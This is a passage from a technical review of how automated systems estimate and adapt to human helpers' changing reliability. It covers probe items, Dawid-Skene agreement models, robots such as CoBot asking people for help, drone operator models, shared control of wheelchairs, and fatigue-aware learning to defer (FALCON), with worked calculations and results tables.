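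The starting estimate matters when there are few probes. If a designer started from the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's testers and gave it as much weight as ten probes, the same 14 catches would give an estimate of 0.51, and the system would decide not to ask the helper.

Simple counting also gives old and new answers equal weight. If the person caught all ten probes in the first hour and only four of ten in the second, the total is still 14 of 20, but an estimate of 0.68 is probably too high for the third hour. The system can count each older answer as half an answer or drop it.

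| Weight of the first hour | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Beta(15, 7) | 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| Half | Beta(10, 7) | 0.59 | 0.35 to 0.80 |
| None | Beta(5, 7) | 0.42 | 0.17 to 0.69 |

Discounting old answers more heavily makes the estimate follow changes in the helper's reliability more closely, but it also leaves less evidence, so the estimate becomes noisier. If the system halves the weight of all old answers every hour and sends ten probes an hour, the total weight never exceeds that of 20 probes. The estimate will fluctuate by chance even if the helper's reliability stays the same.

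### Estimation without known answers

Agreement between people can partly substitute for the right answers when nobody knows them. If two people are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently, they will both be wrong on only 4% of the questions. So someone who often disagrees with everyone else is probably often wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a method for finding errors in patients' medical records.

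Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a crowdsourcing program, describes the method's two alternating steps. The first uses everyone's current error rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is to be correct. The second uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates.

For example, three overseers, A, B and C, judge the same 100 actions, half of which are dangerous. All three agree on 44 actions. A disagrees with the other two on 12, B on 14 and C on 30. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume each person is equally accurate on dangerous and harmless actions.

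The method starts by assuming that the majority is always right, which makes A right on 88 actions, B on 86 and C on 70. It then uses these rates to reconsider the 12 actions on which A disagreed with both B and C. Either A was wrong and the others were right, which has a relative probability of 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072, or A was right and the others were wrong, which has a relative probability of 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037. The majority therefore has a 66% chance of being right, and A gets credit for about a third of each of these actions. The method does the same for the other actions, calculates new accuracies, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

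| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority assumed right | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| After one revision | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| Final | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The final accuracies reproduce the original pattern of agreement exactly. By then, A is more likely to be right than wrong when A disagrees with both of the others. The algorithm takes many rounds to reach these values, and Dawid and Skene describe it as slow but sure.

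The full model estimates hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, along with the share of items that are dangerous. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example with two categories, which could stand for dangerous and harmless. One item in five is dangerous. The first two people have hit rates of 0.75 and 0.65 and false-alarm rates of 0.40 and 0.30. Both answer "dangerous". The third has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, and answers "harmless". The two possibilities compare as follows:

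dangerous: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

harmless: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the item is dangerous is only 11%, although the majority said it was. The model also gives no weight to someone who approves dangerous and harmless actions at the same rate, so a person who clicks "approve" out of habit would not affect the result.

These estimates depend on people making mistakes independently. If B and C are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, they will agree on everything. If A is right 90% of the time, A will agree with them on 66% of actions. The method will estimate that B and C are always right and that A is right only 66% of the time, so it will rank the best overseer last.

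Shared mistakes are common because some items are hard for everyone. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* describes a collection of texts, which one of its two authors had helped to label, where people tended to miss the same difficult names. Similarly, if an approval prompt shows the name of a setup script but not its code, every reviewer may approve a harmful script, and the method will count their agreement as accuracy. Adding an AI reviewer may not help much if it shares the agent's blind spots.

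The method also needs several people to judge the same items, while a coding agent usually has one user. It treats error rates as fixed, so tracking fatigue would mean fitting the model separately to each part of a shift, with less data for each.

### Signs in how people review

Even with a single user and no probes, a system has a record of how the person reviews. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't grow when the agent's actions become more complex. Less frequent disagreement over time is another warning sign. They also propose tracking whether the person asks for more information when the stakes rise, because someone who no longer asks questions is probably not reviewing anymore. They present this last measure as new rather than established.

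Speed and disagreement can be misleading signs of inattention. The specialists in the English breast screening programme sped up and recalled fewer women without detecting significantly fewer cancers, but a system that judged them by these signs would have classed them as inattentive. Practice can also make people faster.

A high approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may usually be right. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a careful overseer who catches 90% of them and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones will approve 97.1% of requests. Someone who ignores the content and refuses 3% of requests at random will approve 97%. If the agent improves until only 0.1% of its actions are dangerous, the careful overseer's refusal rate will fall by more than a quarter, even if they judge requests with the same accuracy.

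An audit of past decisions could distinguish the two overseers, but it takes a lot of work. An auditor should find about one dangerous action among 1,000 approved by the careful overseer, and about ten among 1,000 approved by the random one. Behavioural signs are therefore probably most useful for deciding when to send a probe. A person who suddenly reviews much faster than usual may have good reasons, and one or two well-timed probes would give some evidence of whether they do.

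### People the system no longer asks

Estimates based on answers stop changing when the system stops asking. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers to an expert cannot detect when the expert recovers. A tired helper may sleep well and return fully alert, but the system still has yesterday's low estimate. It therefore does not ask and gets no evidence that would raise the estimate. An estimate that is too high is easier to correct, because the system keeps asking and can detect the helper's mistakes.

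Bad luck can exclude a good helper in the same way. Someone with a true hit rate of 0.8 has a 26% chance of missing at least two of the first five probes. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, those misses leave the estimate at 0.57 or lower, so a system that stopped asking below 0.60 would permanently exclude about a quarter of such helpers.

Feedback on a helper's answers matters more when the helper is less predictable. Mou and colleagues simulated a picture-labelling system whose human annotators became more or less accurate over a session. When an annotator followed the pattern seen in training, withholding all feedback on their answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. When one annotator's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by a further 15 points for a while, feedback improved accuracy by 0.58 points. These differences are small, probably because the machine could label most of the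 pictures well on its own. Feedback should matter more where the machine is weak.

One remedy is to keep sending probes on a schedule, including to people the system no longer relies on. A wrong answer does no damage if the planted command cannot run, but the probes take up attention. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a user who answers 50 requests a day would need about 14 working days to see 20 probes. If one request in five were a probe, it would take two days, but reviewing that many fakes could itself cause approval fatigue.

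People also learn to recognise probes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners caught all of these but only 70% of the rest, their measured hit rate would be 80%. The problem is worse when the system has stopped asking a helper for real help, because every request the helper receives is then a probe.

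Blind testing avoids some of this. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016), a crime laboratory, puts test cases into its normal workflow so that analysts in five sections don't know whether a case is real. But making convincing cases takes effort, and people who know about the tests may start treating real dangers as tests. Buser and colleagues similarly warn that an airport screener may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no fake threat. Employers can also use records of missed probes for workplace surveillance.

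The system can instead let its estimate drift back towards the person's usual level. A helper's past record might justify starting the day at Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.80. If the helper then catches only two of eight probes in an afternoon, the estimate falls to Beta(10, 8), or 0.56, and the system stops asking. If the afternoon's evidence loses half its weight every four hours, the estimate will be back to 0.77 after 16 hours, and the system will ask again the next morning. This method takes none of the helper's attention, but it assumes a recovery that the system has not observed. After only four hours, the estimate is already 0.64, above the threshold, even if the helper has been working the whole time. Basing the decay on hours of sleep instead of hours elapsed would probably work better.

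The system can also occasionally send a real request even when its estimate favors not asking. Robots that learn about their helpers as they travel face a similar choice between asking the person they know best and the person they know least. The expected loss from an extra request depends on the stakes. In the earlier worked example, asking the tired helper instead of acting alone lost 0.9 when the potential harm was 100, while asking instead of stopping lost 8.4 when the harm was 1,000. If the system asked without acting on the answer, the only loss would be from the interruption, but it would learn something only if the right answer later became known, as when a lost robot finds its position again. Sending extra requests only when little is at stake also reduces the loss, but people tend to look harder at risky requests, so a careless answer to a trivial request is weak evidence of how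 they would handle a dangerous one.

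## Robots that plan whom to ask and how much control to share

A planner can use estimates of people's reliability before the robot needs help, for example by choosing a route past helpers who are likely to be in and to answer correctly. CoBot had no such estimates in Rosenthal and colleagues' 2010 trials. When the visitor clicked on the map, the robot moved its entire position estimate to that spot, with a small allowance for an imprecise click. A click in the wrong corridor would therefore have misled it completely. In their 2011 model, Rosenthal and colleagues instead treated each person as a source of observations that can be missing or false.

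### Helpers inside a POMDP

The model is called a Human Observation Provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP. The robot does not know for certain where it is, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each place it might be. Each place has at most one helper, such as an office worker at a desk, who can help only from there. The planner has values for each helper's availability (α), accuracy (η) and cost of asking (λ).

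Asking for its location is an action the robot can choose, just as it can choose to move. Asking doesn't change the robot's position, and the robot receives either the name of a place or no answer. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be outside office A or office B. The occupant of A answers 70% of requests and the occupant of B answers 40%. When they answer, each is right 90% of the time, and a wrong answer names the other office.

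| Response | Probability if at A | Probability if at B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.63 | 0.04 | 94% |
| "B" | 0.07 | 0.36 | 16% |
| Silence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 33% |

The occupant of B is out more often, so an unanswered request makes it more likely that the robot is outside B.

The planner applies a penalty of λ only when someone answers, because Rosenthal and colleagues assumed that a request does not bother people who leave it unanswered. The robot can therefore try doors where nobody may be in. The penalty does not account for the time the robot spends waiting for a reply.

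Solving the model gives a policy, which specifies an action for every belief, including where to go and whom to ask. The detour described earlier, which passed more helpers, was calculated from such a policy on a map with 60 locations and 37 offices. No robot drove it. The model gave a reward of 100 for reaching the destination and deducted only 1 for an answer, which favours detours of this kind.

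### Asking the same person twice

Robots usually deal with a noisy sensor by reading it again. If a sensor is right 70% of the time, its errors are independent, and three readings in a row favour the east corridor over an equally likely west one, the probability of east is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93.

A person who wrongly believes that the robot is in the east corridor will give the same answer each time if asked three times. The second and third answers add no information, so the probability that the answer is correct stays at 0.70. A planner that treated the answers as independent would be 93% confident in an answer that is wrong 30% of the time.

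Rosenthal and colleagues assume that asking the same person a question again always produces the same observation. If nobody answers, the robot takes the best action that does not involve asking. The assumption is a little too strict for unanswered questions, since a busy person may soon be free. It is about right when a helper is mistaken, since only a different helper or new evidence can correct the mistake.

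### Learning who is in and who is right

The planner needs values for α and η, which may be unknown when the robot starts work. The learning algorithm, LM-HOP, estimates them while the robot carries out its tasks, but the costs of asking must be known in advance.

At each step, the algorithm either follows the current plan or takes a random action. The random actions keep the robot from permanently ignoring a helper it has underrated. As printed, the pseudocode makes random actions more common over time, with probability 1 − 1/t on run t. The inequality is probably reversed by mistake, because the robot earned far more than one that always explored.

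After a request, the algorithm updates the estimate for every helper whom the robot might have asked. If b is the probability that the robot was at a particular helper's place, that helper's estimated availability becomes

(1 − b/t)α after silence, and

(1 − b/t)α + b/t after an answer.

On run 10, suppose the belief is 80% for office A and 20% for B, and the estimates are 0.70 and 0.40. Silence would lower the estimates to 0.644 and 0.392, or an answer would raise them to 0.724 and 0.412. The rule for accuracy is similar. An answer of "A" counts as correct for the helper at A and as a mistake for the helper at B, since the helper at B would have been wrong to say "A". Each count is weighted by the belief for that office.

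Dividing by t makes each estimate a kind of running average, which suits a fixed trait but not fatigue. By run 1,000, one reply can move an estimate by at most 0.001. If a helper's availability then fell from 0.7 to 0.4, the estimate would still be about 0.55 after another 1,000 runs, even if the robot always knew whom it had asked. The estimate would fall faster if old answers were given less weight, as in the earlier example with probe items.

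Computing a new plan takes a lot of work, so the algorithm does it only when the evidence clearly contradicts the numbers behind the current plan. It uses Pearson's chi-squared test. For n requests to a helper with assumed availability α, the statistic is

(answers − nα)² / nα + (silences − n(1 − α))² / n(1 − α).

The robot replans if the test statistic exceeds 3.84, the threshold for 95% confidence. With an assumed availability of 0.7, it expects 14 answers to 20 requests. If it gets 10, the statistic is 3.81 and it keeps its plan, but if it gets 9, the statistic is 5.95 and it replans. A designer who wanted fewer recalculations could require 99% confidence, which raises the threshold to 6.64. Because the robot repeats the test as data arrive, the overall chance of a false trigger is higher than 5%, but a false trigger only wastes some computing time.

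### The five-state test

Rosenthal and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small simulated problem. The robot starts in state 1 and chooses between two actions. One takes it to state 2 with probability 0.75 and to state 3 otherwise, and the other reverses these probabilities. It then has to choose again without knowing which state it is in. The right choice adds 10 to its reward and the wrong one subtracts 10. Before choosing, it can ask the helper in its current state, which subtracts 1 if the helper answers.

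The helper in state 2 was available 70% of the time and the helper in state 3 was available 40% of the time. When both were perfectly accurate, the algorithm estimated these rates at 67% and 41%. It converged in 1,000 to 2,000 runs and recalculated its plan 20 to 30 times, or 30 to 40 times when it also had to learn the helpers' accuracy. Earlier methods for problems of similar size needed an oracle and between a thousand and a million recalculations.

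LM-HOP's rewards were less impressive, averaging 3.021 per run, compared with −0.215 for a robot that only explored, 4.742 for one that only followed its current best plan, and 5.577 for one that knew the true availabilities. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP to only following the current best plan, which did very badly when the robot happened to choose the path with lower availability first. But a robot that never asked and always guessed the more likely state would be right three times in four and average 5. Over 10,000 runs of this game, learning about the helpers reduced the robot's reward more than it increased it. Learning should help more where a lost robot would guess right less than three times in four, or where many robots can share what one has learned.

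The estimates also have the bias mentioned earlier, in which the robot attributes part of one person's silence to another. Suppose one neighbour is always in, the other is never in, and the robot visits both equally often. If it always assigns 90% probability to the correct office and 10% to the other when it updates, the estimates will settle at 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. This error pulls neighbours' estimates towards each other, and more data will not remove it. The estimates of 0.67 and 0.41 are off in that direction, although errors this small could be due to chance. A robot that worked out its position a minute later could reassign the silence to the right office, but LM-HOP does not do this.

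### CoBot at the lift

CoBot has no arms, so it needs someone to press the lift buttons. It can wait by the lift until a person comes, or fetch one from an office. Someone already using the lift can press a button for the robot with little extra effort. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, asked 50 people where they would prefer the robot to look for help first. For help with the lift, 60% of the answers favoured checking at the lift first, and for making coffee, 80% favoured the kitchen.

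Whether people thought they would help the robot depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently it had last asked, and how often it had asked that week. They also disliked unnecessary trips. If they came to the lift and nobody else was there, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if someone else had already turned up.

Rosenthal and Veloso built these preferences into a formula for the expected cost of trying an office. In simplified form, it is

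T + α{A + w[W + qU + (1 − e)F] + (1 − w)F} + (1 − α)F.

The penalties are T for the robot's trip to the office, A for interrupting the occupant, W for the occupant's walk to the lift, U for a needless trip, and F for having to try elsewhere. The occupant is in the office with probability α and willing to help with probability w. A needless trip happens with probability q, and the helper succeeds with probability e. Unlike α and η in the HOP-POMDP, w changes with the helper's circumstances and the robot's recent requests.

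For example, suppose two occupants are both in their offices, needless trips never happen, and a willing helper always succeeds. Let A be 2 and F be 15. For the nearer occupant, the robot and the person would each travel 1 unit, but this person helped this morning, so w is 0.3. The expected cost is 1 + 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 15, or 13.8. For the farther occupant, each would travel 3 units, but this person has not been asked for a week, so w is 0.8. The expected cost is 3 + 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15, or 10.4, so the robot should go to the farther office.

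The robot must also decide how long to wait at the lift. Rosenthal and Veloso first modelled people's arrivals as a random process, but under that model the robot never left. They then used a rule from the ski rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how many days they will ski must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them. The robot waits about as long as it would take to fetch someone, then goes to find someone. If fetching takes three minutes, the robot needs at most six, twice as long as if it had gone at once.

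In simulations of two floors, one where someone used the lift every 5 minutes on average and one where someone used it every 10, a robot that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under three minutes. The combined rule was slower than that but faster than waiting indefinitely, and it halved the number of offices visited on the busier floor and cut it by 20% on the quieter one.

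Early data from a real building can give a misleading picture of how available people are to help. When CoBot first had to use the lift, it completed 66 tasks across floors and waited only about one minute on average for help, because curious people followed it around. By a second, preliminary trial, the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before it went to look for someone. A robot that never updated its first-week estimates of availability would plan badly later.

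In a longer record, *The 1,000-km Challenge*, Biswas and Veloso (2016) report that four CoBots covered 1,006 kilometres in 3,199 deployments between 2011 and 2014. More than 93% of the deployments needed nobody to correct the robot's position. Over 80% of the corrections came within the first half-kilometre, largely because the operator had entered an inaccurate starting position. The robot needed two corrections in a row on 26 occasions, and more than three-quarters of the second corrections came within half a kilometre of the first. Biswas and Veloso believe that even operators often found it hard to pinpoint the robot's position. These operators were staff who knew the robots, so familiarity with the system does not justify assuming an accuracy of 1.

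Nanavati and colleagues provide the best evidence that a robot makes better requests when it models changing circumstances. In a user study, a planner that used their model did 1.5 times as well as planners that left out either the person's underlying helpfulness or the circumstances. Those planners made 1.2 times as many requests but received less help on average.

### A drone route that suits its operator

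A drone with only one operator can still choose a route that suits that person's abilities and habits. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a drone that photographs six waypoints on a road network. The drone mostly flies itself. The operator steers the camera, sends the drone round again if the picture is bad, and picks the next road at three of the waypoints. Some roads pass through restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an enemy is more likely to detect the drone.

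The operator's accuracy is the probability of getting a good picture. Proficiency sets the starting values, for example 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, and the model treats the two workloads as equally likely. Once the number of camera tasks reaches a fatigue threshold, such as 10, the model multiplies both accuracies by a discount factor, such as 0.7, reducing them to 0.63 and 0.56. Feng and colleagues combined this operator model with a model of the drone's movements into a Markov decision process (MDP) with around 60,000 states, and software then found the best route for a given goal.

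In one comparison, the drone starts at waypoint 1 and must visit waypoints 2 and 6 on as little fuel as possible. Each leg between neighbouring points uses one unit. The first operator always avoids restricted zones when choosing a road. With this operator, the best plan is to visit waypoint 6 first, return through waypoint 1 and finish at waypoint 2, which uses 8 units. The second operator tends to enter restricted zones, perhaps because of poor training or because a high workload keeps them from noticing the danger. The best plan is then to visit waypoint 2 first and cut through a zone to waypoint 6, which uses 5 units. This plan saves fuel but is more dangerous, because the planner minimises fuel use and treats the operator's habit as fixed.

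The difference comes entirely from the operators' habits, not from fatigue. Feng and colleagues found that the fatigue settings seemed to matter less than the starting accuracy, and that the operator's choice of roads had the largest effect. This is almost inevitable given the model's numbers. Averaged over both workloads, a rested operator gets a good picture 85% of the time and a tired one 59.5%, so tiredness raises the expected number of extra loops at a waypoint from 0.18 to 0.68. Each loop takes 10 time units, so tiredness adds only about 5 time units per waypoint, compared with 60 for each road segment. A rested operator also needs only about seven camera tasks for six waypoints, so many missions would end before the tenth task.

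Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators and chose fictional numbers that followed general trends in human factors research. Their modelled operator also recognises every bad picture, which is unrealistic. Tiredness therefore slows the operator but never makes them miss a target, although missed signals are the main danger in long watches. The counter never goes down, so the planner cannot improve the operator's accuracy by scheduling a break. The assumption that low workload is always better is also doubtful. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite evidence that too little work also harms performance, and note that workload has no commonly accepted formal definition.

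The method is still useful for showing a person the trade-off between speed and avoiding restricted zones. With the more accurate operator, the fastest plan for the three waypoints takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040 time units. The planner can calculate the options in between and let the operator choose.

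If the operator's habits are unknown, the planner can treat the task as a game and look for a route that works whatever roads the operator picks. This protects against the worst case, but the mission can take much longer. The expected time rises to around 3,500 time units when the operator never leaves a road choice to the drone. As a compromise, the planner can assume only that the operator's choices fall within a certain range, and narrow that range as records accumulate.

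An operator's accuracy can also depend on where a drone is flying. Cummings, Pajic and colleagues studied drones that an attacker may have misled with a false position signal. The operator occasionally compares the camera image with a map to confirm where the drone is. The researchers ran experiments with operators and used machine learning to predict from a location's geography whether the operator would get the check right. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (2019) describes how to plan the drone's movements together with a schedule for such checks. A planner that also used the predictions could request checks only at places with recognisable landmarks, which would raise the operator's accuracy.

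Operators may also fly too many rounds for reasons unrelated to picture quality. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) describes an experiment on how many rounds to fly. A drone may fly up to eight rounds over each of ten junctions, and each round adds a photograph but carries a small risk of a crash that ends the mission. Another round is worthwhile only if the value of its photograph exceeds the crash probability times the combined value of the drone and the remaining photographs. Someone who believed that a run of safe flights made the next one safer would fly too many rounds.

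### One operator serving several robots

An operator who serves several robots can become the bottleneck even when fully alert. For example, if each robot works alone for 18 minutes on average and then needs 2 minutes of help, the operator can serve at most ten robots, and only if the requests never overlap. Feng and colleagues mention earlier work on how many vehicles one person can supervise and on how to queue an operator's tasks.

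Requests that arrive at random do overlap. The table shows results from a standard queueing model of this example, in which working and helping times vary randomly around their averages.

| Robots | Time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts | Time each robot is working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.1 minutes | 86% |
| 10 | 83% | 4.0 minutes | 75% |
| 15 | 98% | 10.6 minutes | 59% |

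Tiredness makes this worse. With ten robots, if a tired operator takes 3 minutes per request instead of 2, the average wait rises from 4.0 to 10.4 minutes, and the operator is busy 96% of the time. That leaves almost no time to recover, which may slow the operator further or tempt them to answer without looking. A robot that counted only its own need for help would ignore these effects. Each request makes the other robots in the queue wait longer, so the penalty for asking should rise with the length of the queue.

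Recent work has begun to adapt requests to the operator's situation. The closest example is the learned alert policy of Jiang and colleagues, described earlier, but each of their operators had only one robot and one other task. A scheduler shared by a fleet would also have to decide which robot's request comes first, and would need an estimate of how answers worsen as requests accumulate.

### Blending human and machine commands

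The robots described so far either act alone or stop to ask for help. In shared autonomy, a person and an algorithm control the same machine at the same time, and poor coordination between them can be dangerous. Feng and colleagues describe how an operator commanded a Global Hawk drone to taxi at 6 knots, but automated mission software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway and crashed.

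Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, distinguish two ways to share control. The system can switch control between the person and the machine, or it can blend their commands. Their blending rule gives each possible action a probability of

b × (human's probability) + (1 − b) × (machine's probability),

where b is the weight on the human, from 0 to 1. Switching is the special case in which b is always 0 or 1.

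Their example is a wheelchair in a room with a moving robotic vacuum cleaner. Suppose the user's commands would send the wheelchair forward with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the machine would always go right. In open space, b might be 0.9, so the wheelchair would go forward with probability 0.72. Next to the vacuum cleaner, b might be 0.1, and that probability would fall to 0.08. The rule uses probabilities because there is no action halfway between "forward" and "right". A designer could average continuous commands, such as steering angles, directly, but a well-known problem is that if the person steers left around a post and the machine steers right, the average sends the vehicle straight into the post.

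Cubuktepe and colleagues look for the smallest change to the person's behaviour that meets a safety requirement. For example, suppose the user would go forward half the time, going forward causes a crash 20% of the time, and turning right never does. If the requirement allows a 5% risk of a crash, the wheelchair may go forward at most a quarter of the time. If the machine always turns right, a b of 0.5 meets this limit, and a lower b would take more control from the user than safety requires. In a full problem, a change in one place affects the risk in others, so their algorithm searches for the smallest change across all places at once.

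The method needs a model of what the user would do. Cubuktepe and colleagues inferred one from the commands of five people in the wheelchair task and three in a drone task. They calculate that they would need 1,060 samples of a person's behaviour to be 99% sure that the model's predicted chance of success is within 0.05 of the true one. Someone who gave that many commands in one sitting might be tired by the end, and the model would then combine rested and tired behaviour. A safety proof based on that model might not hold for the person at the end of a shift. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) note in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that such guarantees relate to the model and not the actual system.

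Fränzle and co-authors (2025) address this at the design stage. They learn coarse models of human behaviour from simulations, then calculate whether some controller can guarantee safety in combination with those models. Designers could build one model of alert drivers and another of tired ones, and test both before deciding how to share control.

### Weights that follow the person, and people who object

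In the wheelchair example, b depends on where the machine is. It could also depend on the person's estimated skill or alertness. One simple way is to treat the two commands as two measurements of the right direction and to weight each by its precision. If the person's steering errors have a standard deviation of s and the machine's have one of m, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weight on the person is

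b = m² / (s² + m²).

For an alert person with errors of 5 degrees and a machine with errors of 10 degrees, b is 0.80. If tiredness increases the person's errors to 15 degrees, b falls to 0.31. The formula assumes that both are trying to reach the same place. If the person deliberately turns towards a door that the machine has not identified as the goal, the system may count the turn as an error and reduce the person's control even though they are right.

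People may also object to losing control even when the machine does better. Cubuktepe and colleagues cite earlier studies in which giving the machine more weight could improve accuracy, and others in which users preferred to keep as much control as possible and could disapprove when the robot's commands differed greatly from their own. This conflict is a main reason they look for the smallest adequate change to the user's commands. A wheelchair user may value control over small movements more than a faster trip, which a measure of accuracy alone would not capture.

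Weighting a user's input by alertness would probably cause more objections than weighting it by location. A user can see the vacuum cleaner and understand why the wheelchair turned, but cannot see why the system classified them as tired. Fatigue models also predicted individuals' lapses poorly in NASA's test, so a weight based on their forecasts would often take control from people who were performing well. Steering errors in the last few minutes are more direct evidence. The system can also limit the harm from a bad estimate by reducing the person's weight only near hazards.

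## Deferring decisions to experts whose accuracy changes

A wheelchair can blend its user's steering with its own, but when a system reads X-rays or screens bank applications, either the system or a person usually has to decide each case. Learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that trains a system to make this choice. The system has a classifier, which puts each case into a category such as "fraud" or "legitimate", and a deferral rule, which either keeps the classifier's answer or passes the case to a human expert. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides alone.

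### The standard rule

The simplest deferral rule passes on every case about which the classifier is unsure. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, recount the objection that led to learning to defer in 2018, which was that this rule ignores how good the person is. If the classifier has a 60% chance of being right about a case and the expert has a 55% chance, the machine should keep the case, however unsure it is. The standard rule therefore defers when

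P(expert is right about this case) ≥ P(classifier is right about this case).

A common way to train such a system is to add "defer" to the list of categories. For each training case, the procedure raises the score of the correct category, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert got the case right. With enough data, the scores become proportional to the probabilities in the rule. For example, if the classifier gives "fraud" 70% and "legitimate" 30%, and the expert is right about 90% of such cases, the scores settle at 0.37 for "fraud", 0.16 for "legitimate" and 0.47 for "defer", so the expert decides.

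This training doesn't use the time of each expert answer, so the system learns only the expert's average accuracy. Suppose the classifier is right about 80% of a certain kind of case, and the expert is right about 95% in the morning and 65% in the afternoon. The expert's average is also 80%, so a fixed rule gets 80% right whichever it chooses. A rule that used the expert in the morning and the classifier in the afternoon would get 87.5% right.

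Mou and colleagues call this switch in who is more accurate a temporal crossing, and point out that tracking the expert's accuracy is useful only if one occurs. If the expert's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% but stayed above the system's, the system should defer all day, whether or not it detected the change.

### FALCON: workload and an assumed fatigue curve

FALCON, the method Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues present in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), counts the cases the expert has handled so far in the session. The count goes up by one when the system defers to the expert and stays the same when the machine decides. The count and the current case form the state of a Markov decision process, so the system can factor in how each deferral will affect the expert's accuracy on later cases.

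Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON on simulated experts whose accuracy follows an assumed curve. It rises to a peak while the expert warms up and then declines towards a floor. If n is the number of cases already handled, accuracy after the peak is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))),

where m is the midpoint of the decline and k its steepness. One of their example experts starts at 0.9, peaks at 1 after 5 cases, and has a floor of 0.7, a steepness of 0.1 and a midpoint of 37.5 cases. After 37.5 cases, the exponential equals 1, so accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 0.85. After 60 cases, it is 0.7 + 0.3/(1 + e^2.25), or about 0.73.

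| Cases already handled | 0 | 5 | 20 | 37.5 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The designer also sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the expert. Limits of 55% and 65%, for instance, give a coverage of about 40%. FALCON is trained by reinforcement learning. It tries out decisions in simulation and receives a reward of 1 for each correct final answer. If it defers too often, training raises a penalty on deferring until the share falls back within the limits. A second penalty discourages it from deferring too rarely. The algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, also restricts how much the policy can change in one update, which keeps training stable.

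Each simulated session uses an expert with a different curve, so FALCON has to learn a policy that works for many people. But its only inputs are the case and the count, and it gets no feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right. Given the same cases, it would treat a well-rested expert and an exhausted one identically.

### Saving the expert for harder cases

Suppose the example expert is available for a session of 100 cases. The first 60 are easy and the last 40 are hard. The machine gets 88% of the easy cases right and half of the hard ones. A system that knew the expert's current accuracy but considered one case at a time would give the expert the first 34 easy cases, because the expert's accuracy stays above 88% until then, and give the machine the other 26. The expert, already tired, would then average 77% on the hard cases. Altogether, the system would get about 85.7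 cases right.

If the machine handled all the easy cases, the expert would see 40 cases instead of 74, be fresh for the hard ones, and average 93%. The total would rise to about 90.1.

The case-by-case rule fails because the machine's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy the expert will have reached by the end of the session. An extra case moves every later case one step along the fatigue curve, so the net effect is one more answer at that final accuracy. In the example, the expert would be 83% accurate after the 40 hard cases. The machine is 88% accurate on easy cases, so no easy case is worth handing over.

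The same arithmetic shows that an expert who handles 40 cases in FALCON's simulation gives the same expected number of right answers whichever cases they are and whenever they come. An ordinary system that wrongly assumed a constant accuracy of 85% would also defer only the hard cases and get 90.1 right. Tracking the expert's current accuracy without planning ahead can therefore be worse than not tracking it.

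### FALCON's results

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images, in sessions of 100 or 200 cases. They measured accuracy at every level of coverage, from all-human to all-machine, and averaged the results. The table compares FALCON with the best of four older methods on each collection.

| Images | FALCON | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photos in 100 categories) | 74.0% | 71.0% |
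| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Flickr10K (photos labelled by emotion) | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| MiceBone (microscope images of collagen) | 86.1% | 84.6% |

The CIFAR-100 experiments also varied how fast the expert tired. In one version, all the methods trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test. In the other, they trained on the usual broad range of patterns.

| Expert's accuracy | FALCON, same pattern | Best older method, same pattern | FALCON, broad range | Best older method, broad range |
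|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 79.6% | 78.8% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
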